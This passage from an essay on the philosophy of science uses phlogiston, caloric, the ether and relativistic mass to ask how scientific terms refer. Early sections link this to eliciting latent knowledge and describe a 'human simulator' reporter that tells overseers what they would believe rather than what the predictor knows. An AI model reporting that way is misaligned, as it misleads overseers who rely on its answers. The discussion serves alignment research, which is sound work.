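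Quine and Kuhn disagree less than they seem to, because they set different standards for a translation. Quine requires only that a translation manual fit how people speak, which many different manuals could do. Kuhn also requires it to preserve the connections between a group of terms, which may be impossible. He adds that Quine's linguist is learning a language rather than translating one.

### Scrambled dictionaries

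*For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, which c.trout posted on the Alignment Forum on 4 November 2022, raises a worry about reporters that resembles Quine's. It treats the human teacher's answers as a set of sentences, and the predictor's network as the collection of things the sentences could be about. The reporter is a dictionary that links English words to parts of the network. Even if the reporter always answers honestly according to its dictionary, training may produce the wrong dictionary, because it favours any dictionary that makes the teacher's answers come out true. c.trout gives the example of a "scrambled" dictionary that links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. When people translate between two human languages, speakers of either can point out a mistake, but a predictor provides no such feedback.

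There is a simple recipe for some of these dictionaries. Let $a$ be the thing a name refers to and $P$ the set of things a description applies to. Choose any rule $\pi$ that shuffles the things, for instance by swapping the diamond with an egg, and write $\pi[P]$ for the set that results from shuffling the members of $P$. Then

$$a \in P \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \pi(a) \in \pi[P].$$

If every word shifts in this way, every sentence keeps its truth value. "Diamond" now refers to the egg, but "on the pedestal" now applies to the egg exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal.

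A dictionary like that would not harm the owner, who would get the same answer about the diamond in every case, including those where a camera shows a false picture. The dangerous dictionaries match the teacher's answers in training and give different ones elsewhere. The post describes one that could arise if the predictor includes a model of the teacher's reasoning. The reporter could link the teacher's words to that model, so that "the diamond is safe" counts as true whenever the teacher would think so. This reporter would be a human simulator even though it translates honestly by its own dictionary.

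A more general version rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation. A reporter could work out what the teacher would say and then construct a dictionary that makes it true. The larger the network is compared with the set of answers, the more such dictionaries are possible. More training data and a preference for simple dictionaries would rule out many scrambled ones, but c.trout expects some to survive. The post proposes training the reporter to imitate experts who study how networks work inside, and recording when each of the predictor's concepts first appears. It compares this with the name "Neptune", which refers to the planet partly because of how astronomers named it in 1846.

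### Charity towards a system that knows more

To choose among competing translations, Davidson prefers the one that makes the speaker agree with the interpreter as much as possible. This can go badly wrong when the system is better informed than the interpreter. Suppose a camera is showing a fake, the owner believes that the diamond is safe, and the predictor represents it as gone. An owner who maximised agreement would choose a dictionary on which the predictor also represents the diamond as safe, which is the dictionary of a human simulator.

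Charity permits some disagreement, since Davidson tells interpreters to allow for errors they can explain. In the yawl example, the listener trusts the friend's eyesight because the friend has a clear view. If only the friend had binoculars, the listener should sometimes conclude that the friend was right about the boat. An owner could likewise assume agreement only about things people can see clearly, and expect the predictor to know better about the rest. As Demski points out, an interpreter can only compare another agent's beliefs with its own, not with reality. But the owner can have good reason to think the predictor is more reliable about certain questions without knowing the answers.

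So charity can apply to such a system if the interpreter assumes it is mostly right without assuming that it mostly agrees with people. In practice, the owner would use the easy cases to establish what the reporter's words mean, and then trust the reporter in the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues' first training method also relies on the hope that a reporter that is reliable in easy cases will be reliable in hard ones, and a human simulator would defeat both approaches.

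## Phlogiston and whether a dropped term can have referred

Historians of eighteenth-century chemistry are better placed than the vault's owner, because they know more than the people they interpret. They know what was in the English chemist Joseph Priestley's jars, often better than he did. It is still hard to say what he was talking about, because he described much of what he found in terms of phlogiston, which does not exist.

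### Burning, calxes and a new kind of air

The German chemist Georg Stahl gave phlogiston theory its standard form early in the eighteenth century. He held that anything that burns contains phlogiston, and that burning is the release of phlogiston into the air. Chemists called phlogiston a "principle", which Sankey explains as a basic constituent that gives a body some of its properties. In this theory, phlogiston makes a body able to burn, and a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston.

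Stahl's followers explained the behaviour of metals in the same way. Many metals turn into a dull powder, called a calx, when heated in air. Chemists took this for a kind of burning, in which the metal lost its phlogiston. They thought smelting reversed this, because charcoal was rich in phlogiston and passed it to the calx when the two were heated together, making the calx metal again. Burning wood, forming a calx and smelting therefore had a single explanation. Modern chemists agree that the three belong together, but they think the transfer goes in the opposite direction. The wood and the metal take oxygen from the air, and the charcoal takes oxygen out of the calx, which is an oxide.

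In the 1770s Priestley used a burning lens to heat the red calx of mercury on its own. He got mercury and an unfamiliar gas in which things burned better than in common air. According to phlogiston theory, a calx becomes a metal by taking up phlogiston. Since Priestley had added no charcoal to supply it, he reasoned that the phlogiston must have come from the air, leaving "dephlogisticated air". He thought things burned well in this air because it had more room for the phlogiston they gave off. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who learned from Priestley how to make the gas, later named it oxygen.

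### The weight of a calx

Metals get heavier as they turn into calx, which is odd if they have only lost phlogiston. By modern figures, 100 grams of mercury make about 108 grams of red calx. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, recount how the chemist Guyton showed in 1772 that metals generally gain weight this way. Two years later Lavoisier heated metals in closed vessels and found that the gain roughly equalled the weight of air they had absorbed.

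A few chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Most of its defenders accepted that the metal absorbs part of the air, but maintained that phlogiston also plays a part. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan thought that phlogiston and the absorbed air combined inside the calx to form "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide. But chemists could get fixed air from a calx only if it contained carbon impurities, and Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791.

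Henry Cavendish's version was harder to refute. He had found that exploding inflammable air (hydrogen) with dephlogisticated air produces water. Write $W$ for water and $\varphi$ for phlogiston. Cavendish proposed that inflammable air is water with phlogiston added, and dephlogisticated air is water with phlogiston removed, so that

$$(W+\varphi) + (W-\varphi) = 2W.$$

For any metal $M$ it also follows that

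$$M + (W-\varphi) = (M-\varphi) + W.$$

On the left, the metal absorbs the gas, as Lavoisier said. On the right, it loses phlogiston and gains water. Cavendish concluded in 1784 that it would be very hard to decide between the two descriptions by experiment, and he kept phlogiston. The symbols are modern, but they show why he thought so. Blumenthal and Ladyman argue, however, that his theory conflicted with his own account of acids.

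Priestley had what looked like direct evidence for phlogiston. By 1783 he thought that inflammable air was phlogiston, so he predicted that a calx heated in it would turn to metal. Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, describes how Priestley tested this by focusing a burning lens on lead calx in a vessel of inflammable air. The gas disappeared and lead formed. "I could not doubt but that the calx was actually imbibing something", Priestley wrote. Lavoisier replied that the gas, hydrogen, had taken oxygen from the calx and made water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, where a little more would not show. When he repeated it over mercury, he found the water. This did not settle the matter, since Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory also implied that water would appear.

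### Kitcher's account of Priestley's words

Most of Priestley's names for gases are easy to replace. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* gives carbon dioxide for "fixed air", hydrogen for "inflammable air" and nitric oxide for "nitrous air". "Dephlogisticated air" is harder, because it is short for "what is left when someone removes the phlogiston from air". Phlogiston does not exist, so nothing fits the description. Yet the dephlogisticated air that Priestley breathed was a real gas, oxygen, and he reports that his "breast felt peculiarly light and easy for some time afterwards".

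If "dephlogisticated air" never referred to anything, Priestley's report cannot be true. But if it always referred to oxygen, some of his reasoning is hard to explain. Before he examined the gas, he could infer from the theory that whatever remained after the calx took up phlogiston would be dephlogisticated air, but he had no comparable reason to conclude that it would be oxygen.

Balashov and Rosenberg (2002), in *Philosophy of Science*, reprint a 1978 paper by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who rejects both options. Both rest on the assumption that a scientific term refers to the same thing every time somebody uses it. Kitcher thinks that each use has its own history, starting from what he calls an initiating event. This may be an encounter with a thing, as when Priestley collected the gas and watched mice live in it, and the use then refers to that thing. It may also be a description,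 as when Stahl specified phlogiston as what bodies emit in burning, and the use then refers to whatever fits the description, if anything does.

An interpreter identifies the initiating event by asking which event would best explain why the speaker said what he said. Kitcher judges these explanations by the philosopher Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, under which interpreters should suppose that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected with each other, and with the world, much as their own are. Unlike Davidson's principle of charity, which favours agreement, this principle allows the speaker to be badly wrong, provided that a reasonable person in that position could have made the same mistake.

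What the term refers to then varies across Priestley's sentences. When he infers that the gas left over from the calx must be dephlogisticated, the best explanation of his usage goes back to Stahl's description, so the term refers to nothing. The same is true when he first identifies the gas. He notes that it can take up more phlogiston than common air, infers that it must have contained less to begin with, and calls it "so much dephlogisticated". This description is mistaken, but it attaches the old name to the new gas. When he later reports how the gas felt to breathe, the best explanation of the report is the gas itself, so "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen and what he says is true.

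On Kitcher's account, even "phlogiston" sometimes referred to hydrogen. After Priestley decided that phlogiston was inflammable air, he used the word for the gas he had collected when he recorded its properties.

A term's reference potential is the set of events from which a community's uses of it normally start. For "dephlogisticated air", these events came to include both Stahl's description and encounters with the gas. Phlogiston chemists could switch between the two without noticing, because they believed that the gas from the calx was the substance described. Lavoisier did not believe this, but he knew that Priestley did, so he could usually tell what Priestley meant. Kitcher therefore denies that the two sides lacked a way to state their disagreement. He thinks they would have lacked one only if they could not even list the things a rival's word might refer to, and in Priestley's case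 that list is short.

More careful naming would not have avoided the problem. Suppose Priestley had called his first sample "oxygen" without relying on any theory. To use the name for a second sample, he would still have had to assume that heating the calx always yields the same gas. Cavendish made a similar assumption about inflammable air, which he could produce by pouring acid on a metal or by passing steam over hot iron. He was right, because both methods give hydrogen. If they had given different gases, his term would have referred sometimes to one gas and sometimes to the other without his knowing it.

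### The discrimination problem

Christina McLeish objects that Kitcher has no principled way to tell the uses of a term that refer from those that don't. She calls this the discrimination problem and argues that it has no solution. For example, Priestley had seen that dephlogisticated air supports burning better than common air, which suggests that he was talking about oxygen. But his theory also gave him reason to expect this, since air without phlogiston should have more room for phlogiston, and that suggests the term did not refer.

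If a use of Priestley's term refers to oxygen whenever that reading makes the best sense to us, who know what was in the jar, then whether he referred to oxygen depends on what modern readers believe. This conflicts with the principle of humanity, which was supposed to explain his words through his own beliefs and surroundings. We could rely instead on the physical causes of his words, but McLeish replies that these leave the reference open because of the qua problem. The stuff in the jar was oxygen, but it was also a gas and something good to breathe, and the causal facts alone do not determine which of these kinds he referred to.

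A third possibility is to ask what Priestley would have said if told the truth. Perhaps he would have agreed that he had breathed oxygen and that nothing had ever lost any phlogiston. McLeish doubts that there is a fact about what he would have said. Even if there is, she sees no reason why it should determine what he referred to when nobody had told him.

The objection seems right about mixed cases like the sentence on burning, and Kitcher allows that two accounts of a use may sometimes explain it equally well. The objection is weaker against the report about breathing. Priestley had inhaled some of the gas and felt better, and his report of this is true whether the term there referred to oxygen or, more loosely, to a gas that is good to breathe. A historian can therefore accept the report without settling exactly which kind he named.

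### What a use-by-use paraphrase loses

In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn replied to Kitcher that identifying the substance an old chemist was handling is not the same as translating the chemist's text. A student had to learn "phlogiston" together with "principle" and "element" in their eighteenth-century senses, and modern chemistry has no group of terms related in the same way.

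A paraphrase that changes from one use to the next also breaks up the argument. Priestley could reason coherently, though from a false premise, that the calx has drawn phlogiston out of the air, that the air is therefore dephlogisticated, and that a candle should burn brightly in dephlogisticated air. If a translator writes "air from which phlogiston has been removed" in the second step and "oxygen" in the third, the conclusion no longer follows, and the reader can't see why Priestley thought it did.

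Sankey agrees with Kuhn here, and contrasts "dephlogisticated air" with an ordinary ambiguous word. A French translator can render "bank" as *rive* for the side of a river and *banque* for the financial institution without losing anything, because the two senses are unrelated. Priestley, however, meant "dephlogisticated air" to apply to one substance throughout. Sankey adds that Priestley and Lavoisier would not have meant quite the same thing even when they pointed at the same jar. Priestley took air to be an element and thought the jar held a modified form of it, while Lavoisier thought it held a separate element in the form of a gas.

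Kitcher's method is enough to determine whether Priestley's report of breathing the gas was true. But to understand why he expected a candle to burn brightly in it, a reader has to learn phlogiston theory, and Kuhn is right that no series of modern substitutes for its terms can replace that.

### Matching processes instead of substances

Gerhard Schurz and James Ladyman, in separate work, compare what the two theories imply about chemical processes, instead of looking for a modern substance to identify with phlogiston. The descriptions match up quite regularly:

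| Reaction | In terms of phlogiston | In terms of oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| A metal heated in air becomes a calx | The metal gives phlogiston to the air | The metal takes oxygen from the air |
| A calx heated with charcoal becomes a metal | The calx takes phlogiston from the charcoal | The charcoal takes oxygen from the calx |
| Lead calx heated in inflammable air becomes lead | The calx takes phlogiston from the inflammable air | The hydrogen takes oxygen from the calx and forms water |

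When phlogiston moves one way in one column, oxygen moves the opposite way in the other. Phlogiston chemists also ranked metals by how rich they were in phlogiston, which they judged by how easily the metals burned. Kitcher reads "richer in phlogiston than" as "has a greater affinity for oxygen than".

Schurz goes a step further, to the modern account of oxidation as a loss of electrons, and matches a body's loss of phlogiston with its giving up electrons to whatever it combines with. He also proved that, under certain conditions, when a later theory succeeds in the same domain as an earlier one, some of the theoretical expressions behind the earlier theory's success must correspond to expressions of the later theory. In this example the expressions are "phlogistication" and "dephlogistication", which describe processes, rather than "phlogiston". Ladyman concludes that phlogiston chemists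 had got part of the causal structure of the world right, which he thinks matters more than whether their terms referred.

This explains the theory's successes better than a list of referring and non-referring sentences does. But the correspondence covers only changes, not the locations of substances. In the first row of the table, the metal's phlogiston is supposed to end up in the air, while the matching event is that oxygen leaves the air. A chemist who looked there for the lost phlogiston would find only that something had gone.

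### Whether chemists dropped phlogiston too soon

Philosophers usually assume that by about 1790 Lavoisier's theory was plainly better. Chang thinks they judge the phlogiston theory by its faults and overlook Lavoisier's. Lavoisier relied on caloric, a supposed fluid of heat that was no easier to observe than phlogiston. He held that the heat of a fire comes from caloric released by oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without oxygen gas, using oxygen from its own solid ingredients. He also held that all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid, then called muriatic acid, does not.

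The case of chlorine favours the older vocabulary. The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele made the gas from muriatic acid and a manganese mineral in 1774, and named it "dephlogisticated muriatic acid". Lavoisier's followers called it "oxygenated muriatic acid", but chlorine contains no oxygen. The acid loses hydrogen in the reaction, so Scheele's name is nearly right if we read "phlogiston" as hydrogen, as Priestley later did.

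Chang also finds that chemists changed sides less quickly and less completely than in the usual story. James Watt and the geologist James Hutton kept to phlogiston, and others sought a compromise, using oxygen to account for weights and phlogiston for what we would now call energy. In later work he argues that chemists gave up phlogiston prematurely. If they had kept it alongside oxygen, they might have gone on asking what metals have in common and what makes something a fuel, and perhaps reached ideas of chemical energy sooner.

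Blumenthal and Ladyman compare phlogiston theory with Lavoisier's chemistry topic by topic and conclude that the balance of evidence was "overwhelmingly in favour of the new chemistry" by 1790–1791. They place the turning point in 1785. They accept that some of Lavoisier's generalisations had failed, but argue that his account of what substances are made of was consistent and rested on repeatable experiments, while the defenders of phlogiston had several theories that contradicted one another. At different times, Priestley described dephlogisticated air as a compound of nitric acid and heat, as a simple substance, and as about nine-tenths water.

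Blumenthal and Ladyman have the better case on composition. Chang's claim about what chemists might have discovered is much harder to test, though he seems right that they stopped asking some good questions when they gave up the bad answers. Priestley's changes of mind also support Kitcher on one point. If Priestley's beliefs about what the gas was made of had determined what he was referring to, he would have been referring to something different each time he revised them. But he was plainly revising his opinion of one gas, which he could make at any time by heating the red calx.

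### Does this jar contain phlogiston?

If "phlogiston" means the substance that all burning bodies give off, no jar of air contains any, but saying so can mislead someone who asks about a particular jar. Suppose a candle has burned in the jar until it went out. A chemist of 1775 who was told that the air contained no phlogiston would conclude that it was thoroughly dephlogisticated and that a new candle would burn brilliantly in it, when in fact the candle would go out. A more useful answer would be: "There is no such substance, but this air has lost much of its oxygen, and it will behave as you expect air full of phlogiston to behave."

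If Priestley had asked in 1783 whether a jar of inflammable air contained phlogiston, the better answer would have been, "Yes, if you mean the gas you used to turn lead calx into lead. It is hydrogen, and burning substances do not in general give it off."

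## Caloric and the ether, and what survives when a substance is given up

Caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, and the ether, the supposed medium of light, are harder to dismiss than phlogiston, because physicists used both to calculate quantities that experiments confirmed. Chemists got few exact numbers out of phlogiston, so it may not seem surprising that they could do without it.

### Laudan's argument from history

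Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least roughly true and that their central terms mostly refer to real things. Putnam argued that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan responded by listing a dozen successful theories although, as far as we can now tell, some of their central terms referred to nothing. He counts a theory as successful if it explained a wide range of phenomena and made predictions that came true. His list includes the humoral theory of medicine, the caloric theory of heat and the ether theories of light and electromagnetism.

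Laudan's best example is the ether. The French physicist Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as waves in the ether implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters who looked for the spot found it. Laudan adds that theories about things that do exist can also fail. Most eighteenth-century chemists gave up on atoms because theories about them worked so badly.

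A realist might fall back on claiming that only some terms of a successful theory refer. Laudan objects that realists would then have no reason to demand that a new theory keep the referents of the old one. That loss seems acceptable if somebody can say which terms refer. But Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, insists that scientists must be able to do this while they still hold the theory. Anyone who knows modern physics can look back and pick out the parts that physicists kept. Picking them out beforehand would be more useful, just as the SmartVault's owner would like to know which of their words will still apply when a better-informed system answers.

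### Caloric and the speed of sound

Lavoisier's caloric was a weightless, elastic fluid that nobody could create or destroy. Its particles repelled one another and attracted ordinary matter. Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, list what the theory could explain, including why bodies expand when heated (the added caloric pushes outwards) and why heat flows from warm bodies to cold ones until it evens out. Caloric could also be latent, meaning it had combined with matter and no longer affected a thermometer.

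The theory's most impressive number concerns sound. The speed $c$ of a sound wave depends on how steeply the pressure $p$ of air rises with its density $\rho$:

$$c^2 = \frac{dp}{d\rho}.$$

Newton had assumed in 1687 that the air stays at the same temperature as the wave squeezes it. Pressure is then proportional to density, so $dp/d\rho = p/\rho$. For air at 0 °C and normal pressure,

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{p}{\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{101{,}325\ \text{Pa}}{1.293\ \text{kg/m}^3}} \approx 280\ \text{m/s}.$$

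Sound actually travels at about 331 m/s in such air. The thermodynamics notes *Key examples* credit Pierre-Simon Laplace with removing the discrepancy in 1816, about 130 years after Newton's calculation.

Laplace reasoned from the properties of caloric, as teaching notes from the LSE explain. Squeezing air drives some of its caloric out of the latent state, which makes the air warmer. A sound wave passes too quickly for this caloric to leak away, so the squeezed air pushes back harder than Newton had allowed. Its pressure varies as $\rho^\gamma$ instead of $\rho$. Here $\gamma$ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume, and its modern value is about 1.4. The speed becomes

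$$c = \sqrt{\gamma\frac{p}{\rho}} \approx \sqrt{1.4}\times 280\ \text{m/s} \approx 331\ \text{m/s}.$$

Physicists still use this formula but explain the warming differently. Compressing the air does work on it, which makes its molecules move faster, and no hidden heat has to come out.

### The ether and reflected light

Fresnel thought of light as a sideways vibration of the ether, and supposed that glass contains denser ether than air does. Suppose that light strikes a pane head-on. Write $a_i$, $a_r$ and $a_t$ for the amplitudes of the incoming, reflected and transmitted vibrations. The ether on either side of the surface has to move together, so

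$$a_i + a_r = a_t.$$

Energy must also balance. If $n$ is the refractive index, which measures how much a material slows light, then on Fresnel's assumptions a wave carries energy in proportion to $na^2$. With $n_1$ for air and $n_2$ for glass,

$$n_1(a_i^2 - a_r^2) = n_2a_t^2.$$

Dividing this equation by the previous one leaves $n_1(a_i - a_r) = n_2a_t$, and it follows that

$$\frac{a_r}{a_i} = \frac{n_1-n_2}{n_1+n_2}.$$

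For air, $n_1 = 1$, and for ordinary glass, $n_2 = 1.5$. The ratio is $-0.2$, and the minus sign means that the vibration reverses. Brightness is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the surface reflects 4 per cent of the light. Fresnel also had formulas for light that arrives at an angle. According to the reference page *Fresnel reflection*, he soon confirmed by experiment that they gave the right direction of polarisation for light reflected from glass and water.

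In the theory that James Clerk Maxwell developed in the 1860s, light is a wave of electric and magnetic fields. The electric field $E$ along the surface must be the same on both sides, and for a material like glass so must the magnetic field. The strength of the magnetic field is proportional to $nE$, and in the reflected wave it points the other way relative to the electric field. This gives

$$E_i + E_r = E_t, \qquad n_1(E_i - E_r) = n_2E_t.$$

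These are Fresnel's equations with $E$ in place of $a$, so they also give 4 per cent. Neuenschwander (2026), in *The Laws of Reflection, Refraction, and Relative Amplitudes*, derives the amplitudes from the same boundary conditions. Maxwell still believed in a mechanical ether, but the calculation does not require one.

### Whether "ether" was a name for the field

Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg's *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) offered realists two replies to Laudan. One was to let a term refer to whatever has the causal role that scientists gave its supposed referent. Physicists used "ether" for whatever carries light, and the electromagnetic field does what they thought the ether did. On this view, they were talking about the field, even though they were wrong about what it was like.

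This rule can be awkward to apply to caloric. According to caloric theory, when a hot stone cools in a bucket of water, the water gains as much caloric as the stone loses. In modern physics, the quantity that balances is energy. The theory also holds that when a sound wave squeezes air, the air's total caloric stays the same. But the air's energy rises, while its entropy stays the same. Entropy doesn't fit the first case, because total entropy increases when heat flows from the stone to the water. No single modern quantity has caloric's causal role in both cases.

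Hardin and Rosenberg also replied that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms do not refer. They thought Mendel's genetics was an example, because modern genetics recognises nothing quite like his genes. Laudan asked what entitled them to take today's theories as the standard of what exists, if a successful theory could be so wrong about what exists. Stanford thinks this misses their point, because they only had to show that, if today's genetics is true, an older theory could be approximately true without its central terms referring.

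Stanford's own objection is more damaging. If physicists in 1850 referred to the field while believing almost nothing true about it, then we could be referring to real things now and still be wrong about nearly all their properties. A physicist in 1850 could have applied the causal-role rule without knowing Maxwell's theory, by saying that "ether" names whatever carries light. But this would not have helped anyone decide whether the ether was a solid.

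### Keeping the equations

John Worrall drew a different lesson from Fresnel in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains that he wanted to account for both the success of science and its record of abandoned theories. His answer, structural realism, is that successful theories get the structure of the world right even when they are wrong about what has that structure. Fresnel's equations survived because he was right about how the amplitudes are related, even though he was wrong about what vibrates.

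Votsis and Schurz extend the idea to explanations that involve no exact equation. In the caloric theory, adding heat to a body makes it expand by strengthening the repulsion inside it. In the kinetic theory, adding heat makes the body expand because its molecules strike the boundaries harder and more often. The chain of dependence is the same, but the resemblance is rather loose. The kinetic explanation describes a gas well, but solids expand for a different reason, involving the forces between neighbouring atoms, and water just above freezing shrinks when heated.

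Even when a theory has equations, a structural realist has to say which ones to trust. Laplace assumed that gases push outwards because caloric particles repel one another, and inferred that pressure is proportional to $\rho^2q^2$, where $q$ is the quantity of caloric in each molecule. With a further assumption about temperature, he could recover the law that pressure is proportional to density in a gas at constant temperature. Physicists kept that law but abandoned the equation containing $q$. The historian William Whewell complained of this part of Laplace's work that "his assumptions bear a large proportion to the laws explained". Someone who didn't know the kinetic theory could still treat a high proportion of assumptions as a warning sign, though it ranks equations only roughly.

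Stanford adds the case of Francis Galton, who held in the 1890s that a person gets a quarter of their hereditary material from the parental generation on each side, an eighth from the grandparental generation on each side, and so on. These fractions still give correct averages for some traits in a freely breeding population. But geneticists no longer think they describe how inheritance works, so it would be misleading to say Galton had found its structure. Perhaps a realist can be sure only that successful equations will turn up somewhere in later science. That helps someone predict how much light a window reflects, but it doesn't answer a question about what is in the room.

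### Keeping the parts that did the work

Stathis Psillos argues that realists need to defend only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. On his account, Laplace's result depended on a sound wave squeezing air too quickly for heat to escape, not on heat being a fluid. Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replies that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes.

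They may both be right. Experimenters already knew that air warms when compressed suddenly, so the formula could be derived from that fact alone. Yet Laplace explained the warming with his picture of latent caloric, and he had no better explanation. A physicist who compares the two theories today can tell that caloric was dispensable, but that was much less obvious in 1816.

Psillos thinks that scientists at the time often judged correctly which parts of their theories the evidence supported. If so, we could apply his rule in advance, by believing what they believed firmly and doubting what they doubted. Much therefore depends on how firmly Lavoisier and the Scottish chemist Joseph Black believed that heat was a material substance. *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement* (Cañas, 2025) argues that ordinary standards of historical accuracy are enough to settle this dispute.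 Lavoisier, at least, seems to have had little doubt. Stanford quotes him as finding it hard to conceive of the effects of heat without "a real, material substance" that causes them.

Maxwell was more emphatic about the ether. He wrote in 1873 that when energy takes time to pass from one body to another, "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists" on the way. The biologist August Weismann made a similar mistake in 1892, when he argued that cells of different kinds could not all contain the same hereditary material. Nearly all of them do. Both men misjudged which of their assumptions they could not do without. Stanford concludes that we should not be confident of doing better with our own theories, and these examples make it hard to disagree. But they are only a few cases, and he does not estimate how often scientists judged correctly.

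### Combining causes and descriptions

Psillos also has an account of reference that combines the causal and descriptive accounts. Suppose that scientists introduce a term $t$ for the cause of some phenomena $\phi$. In the 2012 version,

$$t \text{ refers to } x \quad\text{if and only if}\quad x \text{ causes } \phi \text{ and } D(x),$$

where $D$ describes how $x$ is supposed to cause them. "Phlogiston" then refers to nothing, because burning bodies do not give off anything of the kind described. Psillos thinks that "ether" did refer to the electromagnetic field, since the field has the properties that something needs in order to carry light waves. Maxwell would have put more into $D$, including a mechanical medium, and then the field does not fit. If scientists put too much into $D$, nothing will satisfy it. If they put in too little, almost anything will.

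Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, proposes to count only the parts of $D$ that concern conditions in which the theory makes accurate predictions. A term then refers only to something that physicists can specify within that range of conditions. When Ernest Rutherford fired charged particles at metal foil, the pattern of deflections showed that atoms have a small, heavy, charged centre. His experiments did not reveal the centre's internal structure. So "atomic nucleus" referred to that centre, whether or not anyone pictured it as a point.

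Physicists can sometimes estimate a theory's range before they have a better theory. Rivat's example is Galileo's law that bodies near the ground fall with constant acceleration $g$. Someone who suspects that the law fails at great heights can write the acceleration at height $z$ as

$$\frac{d^2z}{dt^2} = -g\left(1 + a_1\frac{z}{z_0} + a_2\frac{z^2}{z_0^2} + \dots\right),$$

where $z_0$ is the unknown height at which the law breaks down and the coefficients are probably not far from 1. If measurements up to 100 metres show no departure as large as one part in a thousand, $z_0$ is probably at least about 100 kilometres. In Newton's theory, $z_0$ turns out to be the earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and $a_1$ is $-2$. The estimate is crude, but it is right, and nobody needs Newton to make it.

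On this account, "ether" did not refer. Its supposed fine structure and mechanical action belonged to scales that nobody could test, whereas interference and diffraction gave good evidence for waves of light at larger scales. A careful physicist in 1870 could therefore have trusted "light wave" and suspended judgment about "ether". This is the most usable of the proposals so far, but it takes $D$ as given, and physicists could still disagree about what belongs in it. It also suits caloric less well, because caloric theory failed at an everyday scale. In the 1790s Count Rumford bored cannons and got apparently unlimited heat from friction, which should not happen if caloric cannot be created. The limit of caloric theory depended on the kind of process, and before such experiments it would have been hard to guess which kind would cause trouble. Rivat allows for such limits, but the method for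 estimating $z_0$ does not find them.

Sabrina Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, objects that a term can refer even when the theory behind it isn't accurate over any range. Her example is Priestley, who referred to the oxygen he had isolated even though he explained it by phlogiston. She would include in $D$ both the properties by which the thing causes the phenomena and practical instructions for producing those phenomena. Early physicists believed, contrary to quantum mechanics, that an electron always has a definite position and momentum. But they also knew how to build a cloud chamber, a vessel in which charged particles leave visible trails. The trails are far too coarse to reveal quantum uncertainty, so the old description of the electron holds within a cloud chamber. Physicists today can follow the same instructions and detect the same particles.

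As Hao stresses, scientists know their own instructions, so that part of $D$ is available before any successor theory. But they cannot learn from it whether anything has the properties in the other part. Phlogiston chemists could describe their experiments as exactly as anyone, but without better chemistry they could not have known that nothing has the properties they gave phlogiston, which is Hao's reason for denying that "phlogiston" referred. Caloric is a difficult case here too. In the 1780s Lavoisier and Laplace built a calorimeter, which measured the heat a body gave off by how much ice it melted. Inside it, something does pass from the hot body to the ice without loss. Whether "caloric" referred to that something depends on whether being a fluid was part of the description, the question Psillos had already found difficult.

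### How much caloric is in this kettle?

Suppose Lavoisier asks how much caloric there is in a litre of boiling water in a kettle. "None" is true, because there is no such fluid as caloric, but he would take it to mean that the water was as cold as anything could be.

A figure for the heat in the water would mislead him in another way. Physicists now use "heat" to mean energy that passes between bodies because one is hotter than the other, and they do not think a body contains an amount of it. Someone could have boiled the water over a fire, or in principle by stirring it hard enough, and nobody could tell which by examining the water afterwards.

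A better answer would refer to his own calorimeter: "There is no such fluid, but as this water cools to freezing it will give off enough heat to melt about one and a quarter kilograms of ice. Less heat than that may have gone into it, because stirring could have done some of the warming."

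## Mass in Newton and in relativity

Physicists kept the word "mass" after Einstein published special relativity in 1905, whereas chemists dropped "phlogiston", which was still in use in 1775. "Mass" often appears in formulas that look like Newton's, but philosophers disagree about whether it still refers to the same quantity.

### Four properties of Newton's mass

Newton defined mass as a "quantity of matter" that arises from a body's density and volume jointly (quoted in Lange, *The Most Famous Equation*, 2001). In Newton's mechanics, mass measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, so that $m = F/a$. Every observer finds the same value for it. Mass is also conserved, meaning that its total in an isolated system never changes, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts.

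Newtonians did not need to decide which of these four properties made a quantity mass, because a single quantity had them all. Physicists have changed their emphasis since then. Coffey (2021), in *On the Ontology of Particle Mass and Energy in Special Relativity*, uses "mass" in the modern sense of whatever determines a body's resistance to changes in its motion, and traces that sense to Leonhard Euler's eighteenth-century work.

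### Two quantities in relativity

In relativity, many formulas contain the Lorentz factor, which depends on a body's speed $v$ and the speed of light $c$:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

It is 1 for a body at rest, 1.25 at $0.6c$, and grows without limit as the speed approaches $c$. A body's momentum is $p = \gamma mv$ and its energy is $E = \gamma mc^2$. Here $m$ is the invariant mass, also called rest mass or proper mass, which satisfies

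$$E^2 = (pc)^2 + (mc^2)^2.$$

Observers who move differently measure different values of $E$ and $p$ for the same body, but they all calculate the same $m$.

The other quantity is relativistic mass, $m_R = \gamma m$, which increases with speed. It lets physicists write momentum as $m_Rv$, as Newton would have done. The physicist Matt Strassler thinks many people like it because it makes Einstein's theory seem at first to be a simple update of Newton's.

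The resemblance ends with acceleration. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, gives the force needed to produce an acceleration $a$ along a body's motion and across it:

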